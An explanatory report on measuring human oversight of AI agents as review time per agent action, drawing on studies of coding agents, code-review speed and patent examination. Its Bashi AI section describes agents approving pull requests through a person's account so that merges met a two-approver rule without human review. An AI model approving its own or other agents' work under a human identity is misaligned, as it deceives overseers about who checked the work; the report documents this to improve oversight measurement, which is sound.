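# Reviewer attention per AI action as a measure of oversight

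## What attention per action measures

Attention per action measures how much human scrutiny an AI agent's work receives. It is the total time, in seconds, that people spend reviewing the agent's actions over some period, divided by the number of actions the agent took in that period. Anyone who records both quantities can calculate it, whether for one programmer with a coding assistant or for a company that runs thousands of agents.

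The measure matters because agents work faster than human reviewers and, unlike them, can work in parallel. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that deploy agents, calls continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale. An organisation that cannot check everything has to decide how much to check, and needs a way to state how much it does check.

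### Agents, actions and reviewers

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use that AI company's models, defines one as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling other software or sending messages to other agents. An agent is usually built around a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, which on its own only produces text. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe how software around the model, which they call the harness, turns this text into action by running the model in a loop. The model plans a step, the harness carries it out with one of the available tools and feeds back the result, and the model plans again. A coding agent fixing a bug may repeat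 this loop dozens of times as it opens files, changes them, runs tests and changes the files again.

An action is a step an agent takes that has effects outside its own text, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message. Planning and reasoning do not count. The nearest equivalent in computer logs is the tool call, a single request by the model to use a tool, and Anthropic treats tool calls as the building blocks of agent behaviour. Their consequences vary widely. In a sample of almost a million tool calls, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, and these were typically emails to customers.

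People can review an action before, during or after it. Approval comes before the action, when the agent proposes a step and the harness holds it until a person accepts or rejects it. Interruption happens while the agent works, when someone watching stops or redirects it. An audit comes afterwards, when a person examines the record of past actions and can correct a fault but no longer prevent it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the usual shorthand, in which the human is "in the loop" (approving each decision), "on the loop" (monitoring and stepping in on exceptions) or "over the loop" (setting objectives and reviewing overall performance).

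Products can require different levels of approval for different actions. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent that IMDA describes, reads files without asking, needs approval in each session before it edits them, and can ask again about a previously permitted command if it looks suspicious. Timing also matters, because an agent that asks only after taking an irreversible action notifies the person without giving them control, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out.

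Much of the reviewing seems to happen after the agent has finished. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers rarely watched their agents in real time and talked most about reviewing finished work. Anthropic found a related shift among users of its coding agent, Claude Code. Newer users let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by a user's 750th session the share was above 40%. Interruptions also rose over that span, from 5% to about 9% of turns, where a turn is the work an agent does between starting and stopping. Anthropic concludes that effective oversight does not require approving every action, as long as someone is in a position to intervene. A measure of review time that counted only approvals would therefore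 miss much of what experienced users do.

Attention per action leaves out some oversight work. Dhanorkar and colleagues also found developers setting limits on agents in advance and drafting plans with them. Writing a list of forbidden commands may prevent more faults than spending the same time on review, but it adds nothing to the measure.

### The ratio and its two factors

Write H for the total human review time in a period and N for the number of agent actions in it. Attention per action is then

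a = H / N

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and its reviewers spend a total of 40 hours a day on them, equivalent to five people reviewing for eight hours each. Forty hours is 144,000 seconds, so a is 14.4 seconds per action.

It does not follow that anyone spends 14.4 seconds on anything. Let n be the number of actions that a person reviews at all. Then

a = H / N = (n / N) × (H / n) = s × t

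where s is the sampling rate, the share of actions that a person reviews, and t is the review time, the average time a person actively spends on one reviewed item, leaving out the time it waits in a queue. The same 40 hours allow very different regimes:

| Sampling rate (s) | Actions reviewed per day | Review time per reviewed action (t) | Attention per action (a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 14.4 seconds | 14.4 seconds |
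| 0.1 | 1,000 | 144 seconds | 14.4 seconds |
| 0.01 | 100 | 24 minutes | 14.4 seconds |

A reviewer who spends 14.4 seconds on every action sees each faulty one, but has time to read a short command and not much more. A reviewer who spends 144 seconds on one action in ten can open the file and see what changed, but nobody looks at the other nine. Which approach catches more faults depends on how steeply the detection rate (the share of reviewed faulty actions that the reviewer catches) rises with review time.

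The review time per action is also an average, and a sensible organisation would not spread its reviewers' time evenly. Reid and colleagues suggest leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules and having people review those that are irreversible, high-impact or novel. If 0.8% of the 10,000 actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, there are 80 of them a day. Spending ten minutes on each uses a third of the 40 hours of review time and leaves about 9.7 seconds for each of the other actions. The overall average is still 14.4 seconds, so the measure is more informative when an organisation calculates it separately for each level of risk.

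More review requests do not mean more attention, either. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two guards, software that decides which actions to refer to a person, where one refers five actions a day and the other five hundred. Unless H also grows a hundredfold, the busier guard samples more actions but leaves less time to review each one. *Oversight Has a Capacity* argues that the outcome can be worse, because a tired reviewer approves the dangerous request along with the routine ones.

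Published sampling rates are hard to interpret or compare without knowing what each one counts as looking. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), less than 0.01% of AI agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review. If "activity" means actions, that is less than one of the 10,000 a day, and even a full hour spent on one action a day would bring *a* to only 0.36 seconds. Anthropic found that 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, though it treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. These figures are compatible because dedicated safety review leaves out the programmer who glances at an agent's edit, and a human can be "in the loop" of a conversation without having looked at the particular call.

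### Oversight needed and oversight achieved

Whether 14.4 seconds is a lot or a little depends on how much oversight the work requires. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines several terms for discussing this, which apply beyond the paper's own subject, the use of AI to carry out AI research. An actor has oversight of a process to the extent that it understands the process and exercises informed control over it. Oversight demand is how much oversight the process needs, and the oversight gap is the difference between that demand and the oversight achieved. Oversight capacity is the ability to achieve oversight, and it includes expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. Capacity can go unused, as when a company with capable reviewers skips review because it is expensive or out of negligence.

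Automation can move each of these quantities in either direction. Agents that take over routine coding leave researchers more time for review, and they produce detailed logs that make their work easier to audit than a person's. But agents also produce more code and make more decisions per hour, and researchers who no longer write code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to find errors in it. Chan and colleagues do not predict which effects will be larger, but they propose 14 metrics for finding out.

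Attention per action, a, divides one part of the oversight achieved, H, by one driver of the demand for oversight, N. If review time stays at 40 hours while the number of actions grows, a falls and the gap probably widens. But demand also depends on how often the agents err and how much harm an error does, so the same number of actions may need less review if agents become more reliable. Systems with similar accuracy can also need different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%, so reviewing 30% would have been enough only for the second.

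Chan and colleagues discuss only changes in demand and do not put a number on it, because different actors weigh safety against cost differently. The same caution applies to attention per action, since no particular value marks the point at which the gap closes. A change over time is easier to interpret than the level on any one day, provided the work stays much the same.

One of Chan and colleagues' 14 metrics, how researchers allocate their time, comes close to measuring H. Software would track this, possibly with an AI system that classifies what is on the researcher's screen. The categories separate ordinary research, such as designing experiments, from dealing with AI, which includes prompting it, debugging it and reviewing its output. A company would report the mean and median share of time in each category and follow them over the months. Chan and colleagues consider this one of the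 more feasible ways for a company to start tracking how automation affects oversight.

They also acknowledge its limits. Time spent is an imperfect guide to quality. It doesn't measure mental effort, so a researcher might spend fewer minutes on a review but think harder, and it leaves out thinking done away from the computer. Researchers with different skill levels or problems are hard to compare, and time use can shift simply because the company's priorities change. Employees may object to the tracking on privacy grounds, and a detailed breakdown could reveal a company's strategy to competitors.

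The share of working time spent on review also does not account for the number of actions, N. Fifty researchers who each spend a tenth of an eight-hour day on review supply the 40 hours in the running example. If their agents go from 10,000 to 20,000 actions a day and the researchers keep the same habits, the time-allocation metric does not change, but attention per action drops from 14.4 seconds to 7.2.

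### Effort and result

Review time, sampling rate and attention per action measure the effort reviewers put in. Measures of result describe what the review achieves, above all how many faults it catches. Proposals for monitoring oversight tend to include both. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), for example, proposes comparing the median review time with the time available for a decision, and separately tracking the share of planted faults that reviewers catch. Reid and colleagues likewise list approvals per hour and time spent on each item alongside a detection rate for planted errors.

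Reviewers can put effort into monitoring without monitoring effectively. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), the effectiveness of monitoring depends on how detectable the errors are, how well the overseer can identify them, and how well the available interventions work. H and N don't measure any of these factors.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) shows how much perceived oversight can differ from effective oversight. In its experiment, 36 people worked on Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a silent defect, one that passed the automatic checks provided. The paper distinguishes perceived oversight (how careful and confident participants said they were), behavioural oversight (what they did to check the code) and effective oversight (whether they resolved the defect). Participants resolved 28 of 71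 silent defects. In 79% of the failures with a valid rating, they had rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5.

Time spent was a better guide than confidence to whether participants had resolved the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved it and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. They also went without typing for 62% of the time in successful tasks, compared with 43% in unsuccessful ones, which is consistent with stopping to read and think. Tracking software that counted reviewers as absent when they stopped typing would have excluded some of their most useful time.

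The case for a measure of effort is largely practical. The measure is easy to collect, because approval software can record when a reviewer opens a request and when the reviewer decides. It can also be tracked continuously, whereas a detection rate depends on serious faults, which are rare. If one action in 10,000 has a serious fault, the company in the example faces about 30 a month. That is too few to tell whether its reviewers' detection rate has slipped from 80% to 70%, even if every missed fault later came to light.

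A measure of effort is also available before anything goes wrong. Workplace safety has a standard distinction between lagging indicators, which count past events such as injuries, and leading indicators, which are preventive and predictive. ASSP (2019), a professional society for safety specialists, takes this distinction from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration. Chan and colleagues warn that many of their own metrics lag, so there may be little room left to act by the time they show a problem. For instance, their retrospectives on defects in AI-generated work can't begin until someone finds the defects. Attention per action, however, falls on the same day that the agents' output jumps.

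Attention per action is a leading indicator only if less attention leads to more missed faults. IMDA advises organisations to track how long reviewers take to respond, because shorter times may signal fatigue or automation bias, the tendency to over-trust machine output. Shorter times may also mean the decisions were easy.

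## Counting the actions and the minutes of review

Two companies can report very different attention per action for identical work, because neither the number of actions (N) nor the review time (H) has a standard definition. Suppose an agent makes 60 tool calls to fix a bug and submits the result as a pull request, a set of proposed code changes, which a colleague reviews for 12 minutes before it joins the main code. Attention per action is 12 minutes if the company counts pull requests and 12 seconds if it counts tool calls.

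### Tool calls, sessions and pull requests

A tool call means roughly the same thing whatever the agent is doing. Anthropic used it as the unit for the broader part of its study, a random sample of 998,481 calls from its public API, through which customers' software uses its models. The company cannot reliably tell which requests belong to the same piece of work, so it analysed each call separately. This approach hides how calls combine and gives the most weight to long jobs with many small steps. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and part of that share may reflect how often coding agents edit files.

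The number of calls also depends on how the agent works. If a new version of the agent fixes the same bug in 30 calls, attention per call doubles to 24 seconds, although the reviewer still spends 12 minutes reading the same change. The figure also depends on which calls the company counts. If 40 of the original 60 calls only read or search files, and the company counts just the 20 that change something, attention per call is 36 seconds.

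In its own product, Claude Code, Anthropic could follow whole sessions and the turns within them. These units show things that single calls don't, such as how long an agent runs before a person steps in, but they vary too much in length to make a good denominator. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1% of turns took over 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes a few months earlier. A count of turns gives a 45-second turn the same weight as a 45-minute one.

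The pull request is closest to what a reviewer reads, but it also varies in size. In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied 33,707 agent-written pull requests on GitHub, a platform where developers store and review code. In the portion they used to test their predictions, a quarter changed fewer than 51 lines and another quarter changed more than 324.

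Agents can also divide or combine pull requests. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes how agents at a London startup split a redesign into eight pull requests, which one engineer approved within ten minutes. An agent then folded seven of them into the eighth, and the engineer approved the combined version, which changed 1,325 lines in 56 files. Depending on the counting rule, this work counts as one pull request or eight, and one approval or nine.

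| Unit | Number in the example | Attention per unit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | 60 | 12 seconds | Depends on how many steps the agent takes |
| Session | 1 | 12 minutes | Can last seconds or hours |
| Pull request | 1 | 12 minutes | Can hold a few changed lines or thousands |

It makes sense to count both tool calls, which measure how much the agent does, and pull requests, which measure how much finished work reaches a reviewer. If attention per call falls while attention per pull request stays level, the agent is taking more steps per pull request and the reviewers have not changed their habits.

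### Weighting actions by consequence

Counting every call once treats a file search like an email to a customer. One remedy is to give each action *i* a weight wᵢ and divide review time by the sum of the weights:

a_w = H / Σwᵢ

The risk scores in Anthropic's study could serve as the weights. The company had its model Claude score each call from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (possible substantial harm), then averaged the scores over groups of similar calls. Sending meeting reminders averaged 1.7, deploying fixes to live web applications 3.6, and retrieving patients' medical records 4.4.

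Suppose 59 of the 60 calls in the example score 1 and the last one, which deploys the fix, scores 4. The weights add up to 63, and weighted attention is 11.4 seconds, close to the unweighted 12. If the company instead gives the deployment a weight of 100, the figure drops to 4.5 seconds. The scores are not enough to decide which weight is right. Anthropic uses them to compare actions, not as precise measurements, so a score of 4 does not mean four times the expected harm of a score of 1.

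Reporting a separate figure for each class of action avoids having to choose weights. Actions can be classed by whether anyone can undo them, which is usually easier to judge than how much harm they might do. This also identifies the actions for which a later review would come too late. If the deployment is the only irreversible call and the reviewer spends 4 of the 12 minutes on it, attention is 240 seconds per irreversible action and about 8 seconds per action for the others.

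Classifying calls one at a time still misses harm that comes from combining them. Opening a customer list and sending an email are both routine, but emailing the list to a stranger is not. Classification also depends on context. Anthropic expects that many of its riskiest groups of calls were security evaluations, which Claude could not distinguish from real use. A company classifying its own agents' actions can make this distinction more easily because it knows which of its systems are live.

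### Oversight without approvals

Anthropic's estimate that 73% of tool calls had a human in the loop also relied on Claude, which classified each call using the call itself and the conversation before it. When staff checked the results, Claude was nearly always right when it labelled a call as having no human involvement, but it sometimes labelled calls as having human involvement when they had none. Some conversations contain the words of someone who isn't directing the agent, such as a user whose message the agent is moderating.

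Humans were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests this is because approving each step becomes less practical as the steps multiply, and because complex tasks may come more often from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

An approval log undercounts oversight because it leaves out people who pay attention without approving anything by hand. Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions by hand but interrupt more often. If one of them watches a session for ten minutes without manual approvals and then stops the agent at its 41st call, the log shows none of those ten minutes of oversight.

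Adding interruptions to the log would record when someone stopped the AI, but not the time they spent watching beforehand. It would also omit every turn that someone watched to the end without finding a fault. Even experienced users let about nine in ten turns run without interruption, and a count of interruptions cannot show which of those turns they watched.

Users also interrupt Claude for reasons other than correcting it. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help to continue alone. Interventions can also fall as performance improves. Among Anthropic's own staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks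 doubled.

H should therefore include time spent monitoring, along with time spent on approvals and later review. A company has to measure monitoring time directly, in minutes, because counts of approvals and interruptions are poor substitutes for it.

### Reading, waiting and open windows

Monitoring is hard to time because developers do it on and off. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers using their usual agents on their own projects, then asked them to draw diagrams of how they supervised the work. The developers distinguished monitoring an agent from waiting for it to finish, and treated reviewing completed work as a separate stage. While waiting, one planned the next task and another sometimes watched YouTube. A third would read the agent's output for a bit, do something else, then return and stop the agent if something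 seemed badly off.

An hour-long session may contain an hour of monitoring or none. A developer who runs four agents at once for an hour has four hours of sessions but at most one hour of attention to divide among them.

Finished work also spends time waiting for review, which Meta (2022) measures separately from reading time. Its "Time In Review" is how long a code change waits for reviewers to act, added up over every round of review. "Eyeball Time" is the total time reviewers spend looking at the change. Meta wanted to shorten the wait, and tracked Eyeball Time to make sure faster reviews did not become rubber-stamping.

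Elapsed time can be much longer than review time. In early 2021 the median wait at Meta was a few hours, and the slowest quarter of changes took up to a day. Suppose the pull request in the example waits 5 hours and 48 minutes before its 12-minute review. Dividing the whole six hours by the 60 calls gives 6 minutes per call, thirty times the true figure. Elapsed time can also move in the wrong direction, because pull requests wait longer when reviewers fall behind. Apparent attention then rises just as the reviewers come under more pressure to hurry.

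A reviewer who starts sooner can shorten Time In Review and still spend just as long reading. Meta conflates the two when it writes that a shorter Time In Review means its engineers spend significantly less time on reviews.

Looking time needs a definition too, because a change can stay open on the screen while the reviewer is away. Researchers who study electronic health records face the same problem. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (Rule, Melnick and Apathy, 2022) reviews 102 studies based on logs of clinicians' activity in this software. If a log shows no activity for three minutes, an analyst cannot tell whether the clinician was reading a note or had stepped away.

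Software suppliers handle these gaps with widely differing cut-offs. One stops counting after five seconds without activity. Another, Cerner, counts a minute as active if it contains more than 15 keystrokes, 3 mouse clicks or 1,700 pixels of mouse movement. It also counts periods in which logged events are less than 45 seconds apart, according to *Correction to* (2022), a notice amending the review.

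A reviewer who scrolls once every 30 seconds for 12 minutes would get credit for all 12 minutes under the 45-second rule, but for only about 2 under the five-second rule. Attention in the example would fall from 12 seconds per call to 2. Because a short cut-off discards slow reading and a long one counts brief absences as work, a company needs to check its choice against what reviewers do. Only eight of the 102 articles reported validating their measures.

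Even an accurate record of time spent looking at a change would miss part of the review. Developers in Park and colleagues' study also ran tests and tried out new features by hand, which can happen outside the review tool. Measurements of time spent writing code can also miss relevant work. *What's DAT?* (2025) presents Meta's estimate of the time developers spend writing each change and distinguishes the activities it covers from relevant ones it omits.

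### What logs show about the reviewer

A platform's log shows which account approved a change, which version it approved and when, but it may not show who made the decision. Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, traced 29,585 pull requests involving five AI coding tools. Agents started at least 96% of those from three of the tools (Cursor, Devin and Copilot), but an agent authorised the merge, the step that adds a change to the code, in fewer than 0.1%. Where automation carried out the merge, the log identified what executed it but not who had decided on it.

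The finding that people keep control of merging depends on how Chung and Hassan classified accounts. They treated an account as an agent if GitHub labelled it a bot or if its name contained a word such as "copilot" or "claude", and as human otherwise. An agent that works through a person's ordinary account would therefore count as human.

Agents worked this way at Bashi AI, a startup that builds credit-analysis software and has an engineering team of three. Manji, the technical lead, ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel, mostly through Manji's own GitHub account, while two engineers reviewed pull requests and wrote code with their own agents. For the study, Manji compared GitHub's records of all 786 pull requests that the team merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026 with saved transcripts of the agents' sessions.

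From 3 October, the team could merge a change into the main code only after it had passed an automated check and received approval from an account other than its author's. By the end of the study, the team had merged 263 changes, excluding routine updates by a bot, and all of them met the rule. But 71 of them (27%) had been approved only by an agent using Manji's account. In 57 of the 71, the change also carried markers of an agent's work, so an agent had helped to write it and an agent had approved it, although GitHub's records showed two people.

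For some of these 71 approvals, Manji made the decision and an agent passed it on. For others, Manji left the decision to the agent. Nobody recorded which was which, so the human review time behind the 71 approvals is unknown and could be zero for some of them. The other 192 merges had approvals from the engineers' accounts, but Manji had no transcripts from their machines to show what part agents had played.

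Manji also asked the two engineers, whom the paper calls E1 and E2, whether they had read and understood every changed line of agent-built pull requests. On a five-point scale of agreement, E1 answered 3 and E2 answered 4. E1 reads "a good part of the diff, but not every line" (the diff shows what changed). E1's review agents read the diff, run tests and draft the review, and E1 then reads their findings and decides whether to post the review. E2 checks the tests that the agent wrote and looks for unnecessary complexity.

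Both engineers found review most useful when they tested a change against something outside the diff, such as real data or boundary values. On one pull request, E1 found a test that failed in three of five runs on E1's machine, although the automated check had passed. Two engineers' answers to their manager are weak evidence of how engineers review in general, but they describe work that the platform recorded only as an approval.

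E1 also described approving a pull request again as "close to zero effort" when an update had left its diff unchanged. This can happen often. Teams can set GitHub to cancel an approval when someone later changes the pull request. At Bashi AI, this setting cancelled 106 approvals between 28 September and 16 October, 29 of them after a change that only brought the pull request up to date with the main code. If a company counts every repeat approval as a new review, its average review time falls even though nobody is reading less carefully.

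### What comments and developers' accounts add

Researchers who have no record of review time often count comments instead. Dao and colleagues measure review effort by adding up the reviews and comments on a pull request, including messages from bots. Excluding the bots barely changed which pull requests they classed as high-effort. But the score counts a word of thanks the same as a detailed objection, and it doesn't count silent reading.

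Code may have been reviewed even when no review was recorded. Dao and colleagues found that 28.3% of agent-written pull requests were merged in under a minute, too quickly for much review after submission. But a developer who had worked alongside the agent might have read the code before submitting it.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, looked at who does the commenting. They studied 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular GitHub projects and found no recorded review for 61.4% of them. The remaining 12,975 divide as follows:

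| Who reviewed | Pull requests | Share of those with a review |
|---|---|---|
| Agents only | 7,625 | 58.8% |
| People only | 1,316 | 10.1% |
| Both | 4,034 | 31.1% |

People thus visibly took part in 15.9% of all the pull requests. That figure is a poor estimate of the sampling rate. It may be too low, because people can read and approve a change without commenting. It may also be too high, because 28% of the human comments gave instructions to an agent and another 7% concerned other automation. The rest included short messages such as "thanks" as well as criticism.

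In projects with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, people visibly took part in each kind at about the same rate, 30.1% and 30.8% respectively. The form of their participation differed, though. Among pull requests with a recorded review, people reviewed without agents in 8.1% of the agent-written ones and 25.2% of the human-written ones.

Interviews give a better idea of what reviewers do with their time. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers took several shortcuts when reviewing an agent's finished work. Some checked the agent's plan and assumed that the code followed it. Some relied on test results instead of reading the code, or skimmed the agent's summary of its changes. Others trusted the agent when it used a library they didn't know. One developer read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on that developer's exact knowledge of the code when making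 decisions.

Twelve minutes of review could therefore be 12 minutes of reading code, or one minute with a summary and 11 with test results. Corrections add time. Some of the developers felt they had to review all the code again after each fix, because the agent might have changed other parts of it. Three rounds of review may produce one pull request, so a company that times only the last round will understate H.

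The measure also leaves out time spent planning. In 102 Reddit threads, Park and colleagues found developers putting more effort into planning so that they could monitor agents less. If a developer replaces half an hour of monitoring with half an hour of planning, attention per action falls but the total time spent on oversight does not.

Rule and colleagues note that self-report surveys are cheap but biased, because people tend to agree with statements and to give answers that make them look good. Direct observation provides more context, but it is slow and expensive, and people may behave differently when watched. A company can use logs for routine measurement and use interviews and observation to check what the logs mean.

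### A recording procedure

Manji recommends recording when a pull request is ready for review, separating active review from waiting, and asking reviewers what they examine and what they leave to automated checks. A team could put this into practice as follows:

1. Log each tool call with its time, session and pull request. Mark the calls that change something and those that nobody can undo.
2. Give agents their own accounts, and count only approvals that people submit themselves.
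3. For every round of review, record when the work is ready, when a reviewer opens it and when the reviewer decides.
4. Measure active time with a fixed idle cut-off, and add time spent testing outside the review tool. Observe a few reviews to check the cut-off.
5. Record monitoring time even when it leads to no interruption. Count each minute of a person's time only once, however many agents are running, and keep planning time separate.
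6. Every month, ask reviewers about a few recent pull requests: what they read, what they tested, and what they left to agents or automated checks.
7. Divide total active time by the number of tool calls and by the number of pull requests. Report both results, with a separate figure for irreversible actions.

The definitions should stay fixed between reports. Rule and colleagues list opaque definitions and changes made without notice among the known problems with health-record suppliers' measures. A team that needs to change its unit or idle cut-off can calculate both the old and new figures for a month, so that nobody mistakes the effect of the new definition for a change in how carefully people review.

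## How long a reviewer needs with each item

An accurate record of review time does not show whether the time was enough. Companies and researchers have studied how much time code review needs since the 1970s, mostly by comparing how fast people read with how many defects they find. They usually measure speed in lines per hour. A rate of 150 lines an hour allows 24 seconds for each line, and 500 lines an hour allows about 7.

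### Lines per hour in code inspections

The oldest of these figures come from IBM. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes a formal inspection by a team of about four: a trained moderator, the program's designer, the programmer who coded it and a tester. Each first studies the material alone. The team then meets, and one member talks through every piece of logic while the others point out errors. The team records the errors for the programmer to fix later. For systems software, such as parts of an operating system, Fagan suggests planning on 125 lines an hour for preparation and 150 for the meeting. With four people at both stages, that comes to about three and a half minutes of human attention per line.

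Inspections of ordinary business software went much faster. At the insurer Aetna, a team of three to five people inspected the code of a 4,439-line program at 539 lines an hour. The design and code inspections together found 82% of all errors known after six months of use. In one systems-software project, the two kinds of inspection found only about two thirds of the errors reported during development.

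The Aetna inspectors read faster and still missed less, more likely because their program was easier to understand than because faster inspection catches more. Fagan did not have teams inspect the same code at different speeds, so the results cannot separate the effect of speed from that of difficulty.

The best-known limits on review speed come from SmartBear, a company that sells code-review software. Over ten months, 50 developers at Cisco used its product to review every change to a conferencing system. SmartBear's own summary, *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, published on AgileConnection, covers 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines. It advises reviewers to review no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time and stay below 500 lines an hour. It concludes that anyone who exceeds 1,000 lines an hour is probably not looking at the code at all.

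*Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, a mikeconley.ca blog post about the full study, explains where the limits come from. SmartBear did not fully trust the defect records in its software, so it counted defects from the reviewers' discussions in 300 randomly chosen reviews. It found none in 61% of them. Reviewers found more defects per thousand lines than average when they read fewer than 400 lines an hour, and fewer than average in 87% of cases when they read more than 450.

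Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because defects per thousand lines equal defects found per hour divided by thousands of lines read per hour. SmartBear also reports that reviewers found defects at a fairly steady rate, around 15 an hour. At that rate, someone reading 300 lines an hour finds 50 defects per thousand lines, and someone reading 1,000 lines an hour finds 15. Slower reviewers may have found more defects per line because they read more carefully, or they may have been slower because they kept stopping to discuss the defects they found.

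SmartBear also didn't know how many defects the code contained, so a low count could mean either clean code or careless review. In about 15% of the reviews, the code's author had added notes to guide the reviewer, and reviewers found hardly any defects in these changes. SmartBear read a sample and concluded that authors had caught their own mistakes while writing the notes, but the writer at mikeconley.ca suspects that the notes made reviewers less critical. The same ambiguity arises when a coding agent submits its work with a confident summary.

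Kemerer and Paulk (2009) come closer to isolating the effect of speed in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*. They analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, written under the Personal Software Process, in which programmers log their own time and defects and review their own work. After accounting for programmer ability and other features of the process, they found that review speed significantly affected the share of defects removed. Programmers who reviewed 200 lines an hour or fewer found more than half of the defects in their code and nearly two thirds of those in their designs.

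| Study | What it covers | Lines of code per hour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fagan, systems software | Planning rate for teams of about four | 150 | Design and code inspections found about two thirds of errors in one project |
| Fagan, Aetna | One program, three to five inspectors | 539 | Design and code inspections found 82% of errors |
| SmartBear at Cisco | 2,500 reviews, 300 of them checked by hand | Above 450 | Fewer defects per thousand lines than average in 87% of cases |
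| Kemerer and Paulk | Programmers' reviews of 371 and 246 programs | 200 or fewer | Reviews found more than half of code defects |

At 200 lines an hour, the 12-minute review in the earlier example covers 40 lines. Agents often submit much more. A quarter of the pull requests that Dao and colleagues used to test their predictions changed more than 324 lines, which would take over an hour and a half to read. The 1,325-line redesign at Bashi AI would take more than six hours. Some changed lines are documentation or generated files that need less attention, but these estimates would have to shrink a great deal to match the time reviewers often spend.

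### Reviewing code that agents wrote

It is unclear whether these rates suit agent-written code. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), most research on such code relies on public records of reviews and comments, which offer limited insight into how individual reviewers assess a change. Studies also differ on whether AI-generated or human-written code gets more discussion. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-generated code. In the projects that Duma and colleagues compared, among pull requests with at least one human comment, those written by agents averaged 2.19 human comments and those written by people averaged 2.57. Neither count measures the minutes reviewers spent or the share of faults they caught.

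In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) measured review time with an eye tracker. They asked 32 software practitioners to review four short Python files and labelled some passages as AI-generated. People had actually written all of the code, and each passage carried the label for only some participants, so differences in the code itself could not explain the result.

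Participants spent longer looking at the labelled passages, up to 60% longer where the code was more complex. Their eyes moved across the code in steps of about the same length, which Khojah and colleagues take to mean that they read no more thoroughly. The researchers planted faults in the files to make the task realistic but did not measure how many the participants found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped. The files averaged 77 lines, and participants had at most ten minutes for each. Even those who used all ten minutes read about 460 lines an hour, more than twice the rate that Kemerer and Paulk found effective.

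Dissanayake and colleagues linked longer work to better results, but their participants chose how long to spend. A stronger test would vary the time available for reasons unrelated to the item.

### Patent examiners with fewer hours

The US Patent Office cuts the time an examiner gets for each application by roughly 10 to 15% with each promotion. An examiner reads the application, searches earlier patents and publications (the "prior art") and decides whether the invention is new and not obvious. This takes 19 hours on average. The time allowed depends on the technical field and the examiner's pay grade. An examiner of artificial intelligence patents gets 45.1 hours per application at grade GS-7 and 23.4 at GS-14.

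In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications that the U.S. patent office decided between 2002 and 2012. Overall, examiners granted 68% of applications. As an examiner rose from GS-7 to GS-14 and the time allowed per application fell by about half, the grant rate rose by 10 to 19 percentage points. The lower estimate also accounts for years of experience.

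Promoted examiners also seem to have searched less. In the patents they granted, the share of prior art that they, rather than the applicant, had found fell by 2 to 5 percentage points between grades GS-7 and GS-14. They also rejected inventions as obvious less often. These rejections take the most time because an examiner may have to combine several documents to make the argument. Other kinds of rejection did not fall in the same way.

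The additional patents appear to have been weaker. Many applicants also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices have similar standards but spend more on each application. Among US patents with applications in both places, those granted by GS-14 examiners were 7 percentage points less likely to be granted in both than those granted by GS-7 examiners. Frakes and Wasserman call this an imperfect benchmark, but the gap makes it less likely that promoted examiners granted more patents simply because they had become better at recognising good inventions.

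This is stronger evidence than a correlation between review time and faults found, because hard items take longer. In an ordinary review log, the longest reviews may be of the hardest changes, where reviewers also miss the most faults. Extra time could then look useless or even harmful, even if every minute of it had helped. Comparing patent examiners' hours across fields has the same problem. A GS-14 examiner of artificial intelligence applications gets more time than a GS-7 examiner of simple tools, who gets 19.7 hours, but has harder applications to judge.

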